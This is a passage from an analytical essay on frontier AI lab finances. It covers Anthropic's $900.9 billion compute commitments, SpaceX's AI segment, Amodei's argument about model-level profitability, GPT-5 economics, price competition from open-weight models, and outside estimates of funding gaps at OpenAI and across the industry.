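Its spending commitments are about four times as large. The November 2 amendment put them at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments are spread over almost two decades:

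| Period | Commitments, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Anthropic's liquidity in September would cover the first year's commitments twice over. Together with the proceeds of the share sale, it would cover half of what falls due by the end of 2030. Revenue has to pay for much of the rest. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's commitments and far below the yearly average for the period that follows. Commitments average less after 2030, but Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts, so the drop doesn't mean that it expects to need less compute.

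Estimates differ on how much of this Anthropic could cancel. Reuters counted $518 billion in commitments to six partners in the September draft, about 80 percent of which was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing and found that 70 percent, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the most complete breakdown of these commitments. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is in agreements that a party could terminate or that depend on unmet conditions, such as the supplier securing financing, a site or regulatory approval. The other $681.6 billion, or 76 percent, is firm. Of the $69.8 billion due in the first twelve months, about 94 percent is firm, and only $4.3 billion is in terminable or conditional agreements. The firm share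 could rise, because a conditional contract becomes binding once the supplier meets the conditions.

The three big cloud companies hold the clearest guarantees of payment from Anthropic. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, though each payment falls due only as the supplier delivers (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). On the Google contract, the prospectus reads: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

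Anthropic estimates that it will pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that have no fixed price. The $900.9 billion total excludes these payments.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. Many of the largest have no long-term contract and could stop spending. The top five brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies, so enforcing those policies reduces its sales.

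### From renting to owning

Anthropic's capital expenditure has been tiny because it has mostly rented chips that its partner buys. Under a newer arrangement called Anthropic Direct, it will in some cases buy the chips itself and equip dedicated data centers that other companies operate. It expects this to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity.

Owning equipment will probably help Anthropic's operating result and hurt its free cash flow, at least at first. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost. For a $10 billion center, Anthropic would have to pay about $8 billion for equipment before the center began operating, more than twice its free cash flow for the first half of 2026. If the equipment lasted five years, Anthropic would record $1.6 billion a year in depreciation.

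Reuters found about $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to the chip supplier Broadcom in Anthropic's September draft. US accounting rules treat some long equipment leases, called finance leases, much like purchases on credit. The repayments count as financing, so they appear in neither operating cash flow nor capital expenditure. If Anthropic's leases are finance leases, its free cash flow will leave out most of what it pays for the equipment, and a reader will have to subtract the repayments to see how much cash the business uses.

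Other companies have borrowed to buy some of this equipment. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a financing vehicle (a company set up to hold particular assets) that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic's lease payments have to service that debt. Anthropic also depends on its suppliers' ability to raise finance, because a supplier that can't may deliver the capacity late or not at all.

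### SpaceX's AI segment

xAI has not published separate accounts since SpaceX absorbed it. Its results are part of a business segment that SpaceX first called AI and later renamed Super Intelligence. SpaceX reported an operating loss for the segment of $1.56 billion in 2024, about $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At the first-quarter rate, the loss for the whole of 2026 would have been almost $10 billion.

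The segment's revenue then rose to $7.56 billion in the third quarter, three times its first-quarter loss. Growth that large can bring a segment to or near an operating profit if its running costs grow more slowly. But the segment's capital expenditure that quarter was $16.44 billion, so even with no running costs, its revenue would have fallen $8.9 billion short of paying for the new equipment.

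That spending barely affects the operating result at first. The $16.44 billion of equipment adds nothing to depreciation until it is in service, and then adds about $0.8 billion a quarter if it lasts five years. If the segment broke even in a quarter with $2 billion of depreciation, it would generate about $2 billion of cash from operations, spend $16.4 billion on equipment and burn about $14.4 billion.

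If SpaceX spent the same amount every quarter, its quarterly depreciation would rise by another $0.8 billion each time. After a year, depreciation on the new equipment alone would be $3.3 billion a quarter, and after five years depreciation would equal the spending. To report an operating profit during a building boom, the company therefore needs revenue to rise fast enough to cover costs it has already paid in cash but not yet recorded as expenses.

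SpaceX plans to spend even more. Its fourth-quarter guidance is $35 billion to $40 billion for the whole company, which also builds rockets and satellites. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists $51.3 billion in cash and cash equivalents on September 30, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025. The planned spending equals roughly 70 to 80 percent of that cash. SpaceX could also use what it earns during the quarter, sell any other investments it has or borrow more.

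The segment's results can't show whether developing Grok is profitable, because they combine Grok with advertising on the social network X, the coding tool Cursor, and rent from data centers that SpaceX leases to other companies. A rise in the segment's profit could come from any of these. Dividing the costs would also be hard, since the same data centers can train Grok one month and be leased to another company the next. The segment's loss is therefore a poor measure of xAI's performance as a model developer and isn't comparable with OpenAI's or Anthropic's operating loss.

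### Anthropic as SpaceX's tenant

Anthropic is one of the companies that rent compute from SpaceX. It pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data center clusters under an agreement that runs through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

At the full rate, the lease costs Anthropic $3.75 billion a quarter, which is half of the segment's third-quarter revenue and more than a fifth of Anthropic's running costs. It lowers Anthropic's operating result and raises the segment's. Adding up the frontier labs' revenue would count the same money twice, once when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays SpaceX.

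Three years at this rate would cost $45 billion, but if Anthropic gave notice today, it would owe only about $3.75 billion more. Reuters reported that Anthropic's agreements with xAI could give it capacity worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, so they must include other deals besides this lease. The xAI agreements, which Reuters also found easier to exit than the contracts with the cloud companies, may make up a large part of the $213.8 billion that is conditional or can be terminated.

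The lease may also account for much of the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter, since a contract with a 90-day exit is effectively short-term. If so, it is the kind of capacity Anthropic intends to replace as its cheaper long-term capacity comes online. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant, or use the chips for Grok and lose the rent. SpaceX could also end the lease first, while Anthropic still needed the capacity.

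## Can frontier AI become profitable? The models and the arguments

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an AI company can lose money every year even if every model it makes is profitable. A lab pays to train a model one year and sells it the next. By then the lab is also training a successor that costs several times as much, and that cost exceeds the profit on the earlier model.

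Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an example Amodei gave in a conversation with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In it, each model costs ten times as much to train as the last and brings in twice its training cost the following year. The 2026 column extends the example to a year in which training costs stop growing.

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
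| Revenue from last year's model | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Cost of training the next model | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **Company's result** | **−0.1** | **−0.8** | **−8** | **+10** |

Suppose each dollar of training eventually earns *r* dollars, after the cost of running the model for users, and each model costs *g* times as much to train as the last. If last year's model cost *C* to train, this year's result is *C* × (*r* − *g*). Each model is profitable if *r* is above 1, but the company is profitable only if *r* is above *g*. The example leaves out the cost of running the models and has an *r* of 2, while *g* falls from 10 to 1.

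Amodei used more generous numbers in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so *r* is 3, while its successor costs $10 billion to train. He also said the industry's compute is growing about threefold a year, while Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold. If training costs grow at those rates, a lab needs an *r* of 3 or 4 to break even, not counting staff pay.

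The argument holds only if a model earns back its training cost before rivals overtake it, and if growth in training costs eventually slows. Amodei also told Collison that if models stop improving, the lab takes a one-time loss on its last, largest investment and the business returns to its previous scale.

### GPT-5 and the models Anthropic sold in 2026

The research group Epoch AI tested the first condition on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so the paper covers everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. The group estimated the costs from press reports and staff numbers, and revised the estimates in March 2026.

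| GPT-5's time as flagship | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Running the models, for paying and free users | 4 |
| **Gross profit** | **2** |
| Staff outside research | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administration | 0.2 |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | 5 |

OpenAI's gross margin was an estimated 30 percent or so, with a likely range of 25 to 45 percent. The company roughly broke even after paying for staff, marketing and administration, excluding research costs and Microsoft's share of its revenue.

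GPT-5 did not recover its research costs. It earned $2 billion of gross profit in its four-month run, against $5 billion of research spending, and at that pace would have needed about ten months to cover it. Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. The $5 billion is a rough allocation, because some of that research will also have helped later models and some of the research behind GPT-5 predates that spending.

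OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked three months after the revision, barely change the result. They show $19.2 billion of research spending in 2025, compared with the $15 billion Sevilla and colleagues had assumed, and imply a gross margin of 43 percent. With those inputs, GPT-5 earned about $2.6 billion against $6.4 billion of research, so it still recovered about 40 percent of that cost.

Anthropic's 2026 results fit Amodei's argument much better. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, up 135 percent from a year earlier. Revenue rose 1,300 percent, to $16.3 billion. Those figures imply that gross margin rose from about 12 percent to about 85 percent. The $2.4 billion may leave out some costs, such as free users or the cloud partners' cut, but a second estimate also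 suggests high margins. Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity that costs $10 million to $15 million.

Anthropic's gross profit for those six months was therefore about $13.9 billion. Epoch AI takes its 2025 spending on research compute to be $4.1 billion, and its entire running costs that year were $12.65 billion. Even if the models on sale in early 2026 had to pay for everything Anthropic did in 2025, they had done so by June. (Anthropic will have trained some of them in 2026, which flatters the comparison.)

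The next models cost more, as Amodei's argument predicts. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research in the first half. That can't be in addition to the $2.4 billion, because compute would then have cost more in the first quarter than all of Anthropic's running costs. The $9.7 billion is more likely the total for compute, which would leave about $7.3 billion for research. Annualized, that is about 3.6 times what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025, while annualized gross profit was nearly seven times that 2025 spending. So *r* was well above *g*, and Anthropic made a small loss only because of its other costs, such as staff and stock-based compensation.

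OpenAI's 2025 results and Anthropic's 2026 results differ mainly in how much revenue each company got from its computing. Anthropic's one good half-year shows that a frontier lab can meet the first condition, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic can be profitable.

### Whether a lab can ever stop training

Sceptics' second objection is that if OpenAI has to keep spending on research at its 2025 rate to stay in business, research is an ordinary running cost, and calling it an investment in future profit is misleading. Their best numbers come from Ed Zitron's leak of the OpenAI accounts, which show that the company spent $1.47 on research for each dollar of revenue that year. Dwarkesh Patel put this objection to Amodei, saying that a lab that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model.

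Amodei agrees that a lab can't stop doing research, but he expects research to settle at a stable share of the business for two reasons. Each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous spending, so at some point a lab gains more by using the next dollar to serve customers. And compute can't triple every year in an economy that he expects to grow by at most 10 to 20 percent a year.

In his illustration of that stable state, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes to research, and the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. At $100 billion in revenue, it would break even with a gross margin of 50 percent.

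Labs can sustain margins that high only if competition is limited. Amodei expects only three or four labs to survive because entry is expensive, and he cites the Cournot model, in which a few firms each choose how much to produce and the price stays above cost. But in the simplest version, with *n* equal firms selling the same product, the margin is 1/(*n* × *e*), where *e* is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent. With three firms and an *e* of 2, the margin is 17 percent. That is above zero, as Amodei says, but far too little to pay for research on the scale of his illustration. His case therefore depends more on his other argument, that the labs' products differ, than on the small number of labs.

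His two conditions may also conflict. If training costs leveled off because larger models were no longer much better, rivals would find it easier to catch up, and *r* would fall along with *g*.

A lab in trouble could still cut its training budget without eliminating it. Anthropic would have made a large profit in the first half of 2026 if it had halved its research compute, and would probably have kept most of its customers for a while. The cash saved depends on the lab's contracts. If it has to pay for the chips anyway, it saves money only if it uses them to serve customers or passes the capacity on to someone else.

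### Cheap models and falling prices

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Many companies can offer the same one without having to recover the cost of training it, so competition pushes its price toward the cost of running it. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B, at $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process), with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $3.00. The two perform similarly on some benchmarks. A comment on the May 2026 post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* compares output prices of $25 per million tokens for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and $3.48 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro once a temporary discount ended.

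Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold while cheaper models like DeepSeek were on the market, so many customers evidently think its models are worth the higher price. For a programming task that takes a million output tokens, Opus costs about $21.50 more than DeepSeek. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, Opus is the better buy when it saves at least 13 minutes of fixing mistakes.

That reasoning fails once the cheap model does the task equally well. Dubach cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year. A lab therefore can't rely for long on income from what its current models do, and has to keep finding work that cheaper models can't handle. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that even if costs keep falling, customers' total spending has to keep rising for the labs to become profitable.

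Margins are thin enough for modest price cuts to matter. If Anthropic had charged 10 percent less in the third quarter of 2026 and sold no more, it would have lost about $1.7 billion of revenue, which is more than its operating profit of $1.4 billion before the donation charge.

### Long contracts and customers who can leave

Kahn's main concern is that Anthropic has committed to buying compute for years, while about 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage and often have the right to cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments.

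Anthropic has started to offer cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which would pay for less than two months of the compute commitments due in the following year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less worried, noting that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. Using only $10 billion so far is impressive for a company of this size, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic can pay its commitments, because most of them haven't come due yet.

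Fixed costs make profit very sensitive to revenue, an effect called operating leverage. A hypothetical lab has $60 billion of revenue this year, expects revenue to double in each of the next two years, and has signed compute contracts to match that growth.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute under contract | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Staff and other costs | 20 | 30 | 50 |
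| **Result if revenue doubles each year, as planned (120, then 240)** | **+30** | **+80** | **+110** |
| **Result if revenue grows half as fast (90, then 135)** | **0** | **−25** | **−25** |
| **Result if revenue doesn't grow (60, then 60)** | **−30** | **−100** | **−130** |

The lab loses money even if its revenue grows 50 percent a year, which would be extraordinary in most industries. If revenue doesn't grow at all, its loss over the two years exceeds its revenue for the same period.

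The lab could cut costs, but not by enough to avoid a loss. Ending 6 percent of its compute contracts, about the share of Anthropic's first-year commitments that is terminable or conditional, would save $12 billion. Halving staff and other costs would save another $25 billion. The lab would still lose $93 billion, though it could use its many idle chips for research.

Amodei told Patel that labs buy data center capacity in advance, so they make a profit when they have underestimated demand and a loss when they have overestimated it. He said a lab that bought capacity for a boom would go bankrupt if the boom arrived a year late. Fortune (2026) reports that he said building too fast could be "ruinous" even if forecasts are only slightly off.

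### What outside analysts calculate

HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*. The bank's analysts expected OpenAI to have compute costs of $792 billion from late 2025 through 2030, and revenue of $213 billion in 2030.

News reports disagree about how HSBC calculated the $207 billion gap. Techzine treats $282 billion of free cash flow as money coming in, to which HSBC added $67.5 billion from other sources: Nvidia's promised investment and sales of AMD shares, undrawn credit and equity, and cash in hand. Subtracting both amounts from $792 billion leaves a gap of about $442 billion, more than twice HSBC's figure. Lichtenberg writes that cumulative free cash flow is negative, which fits HSBC's figure much better. If OpenAI burns $282 billion and has $67.5 billion to cover it, the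 gap is about $215 billion.

The result depends heavily on the share of users who pay, which HSBC assumed would rise from 5 percent to 10 percent by 2030. At 20 percent, OpenAI would have $194 billion more revenue, which would close nearly the whole gap.

Parts of HSBC's model became outdated in 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion early in the year, more than half of what HSBC thought it needed. In July, OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, far above HSBC's figure, but also more spending on compute and infrastructure. It expects to burn $278 billion in cash, almost exactly what HSBC seems to have calculated.

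OpenAI gives Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a total of $38 billion. According to *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), by the data firm PitchBook, OpenAI can't reach positive cash flow before its infrastructure obligations peak without that cap, which payments should reach around 2028. Sevilla and colleagues put Microsoft's share at about 20 percent. On OpenAI's own revenue forecast, an uncapped share at that rate would cost $70 billion in 2030, more than the roughly $40 billion of positive cash flow it forecasts for that year. PitchBook adds that the terms after 2030 are not public.

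In October, the research firm Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centers across the industry need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. It expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion, as Hong (2026) explains in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*.

The result depends most on the assumption that no more than 30 percent of spending on AI products will reach the data centers. If the $3.6 trillion that reaches them is 30 percent, customers spend $12 trillion in total. At a 50 percent share, the data centers would get $6 trillion, and at 71 percent there would be no gap. Hong also mentions AI revenue of $4.4 trillion "by 2030", which fits the $12 trillion total only if it is the figure for that single year.

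Part of the gap is also a delay, because the calculation stops at the end of 2030. Gartner expects annual capital spending to approach $2 trillion by 2030, and equipment bought that year will have earned very little by December. Gartner thinks the 12 percent return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

The $4.9 trillion gap is a direct problem for data center owners but only an indirect one for the labs. The labs' spending on compute is the owners' revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on compute. If that share fell to 30 percent, Anthropic would be far more profitable, but its suppliers would be worse off unless Anthropic's revenue grew enough to offset the lower share. Labs and data center owners can both do well only if customers spend much more.

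### If funding tightens

Financial leaders said on November 3, 2026, that technology companies will need to raise more capital to meet demand for AI, but that the industry risks a correction (AsiaOne, *Big-ticket tech deals need to keep pace with AI boom*, 2026). Worries about AI spending had already set off a new wave of selling in technology stocks in the preceding weeks. The sums are large even for the big cloud companies. Fortune reported in February that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion.

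Trouble at a lab could spread, because some of its suppliers are also its investors. OpenAI, for example, spends much of its money on the data centers of Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. As long as investors are willing to keep funding OpenAI, this spending raises Microsoft's sales and the value of its stake. If OpenAI had to cut back, both would fall.

A funding shortage would affect OpenAI first. If its December forecast holds and investors have paid in nothing more since March, it will start 2027 with roughly $32 billion, which would last less than ten months at the rate it expects to burn cash that year. HSBC thought borrowing might be the hardest way for OpenAI to raise money, because Oracle and Meta had already borrowed so much for data centers.

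OpenAI could also try to get out of some of its contracts. HSBC's analysts called OpenAI's flexibility to adjust its commitments "one unknown parameter", according to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*. They expected suppliers to be open to negotiation, since less capacity would be better for everyone than OpenAI running out of cash to pay its bills. A large cloud company can probably afford to agree, but a smaller one that borrowed to build for a single customer may not survive the lost revenue, and its lenders would then take the loss.

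Anthropic has far more cash and burns little, so it depends less on new investors. It is exposed through its suppliers, some of which still have to finance the data centers they have promised. If lenders cut back, some of those data centers would never open. Anthropic would owe less, but would also have less capacity to sell, or would have to keep renting at the short-term prices that pushed down its margin in the third quarter.
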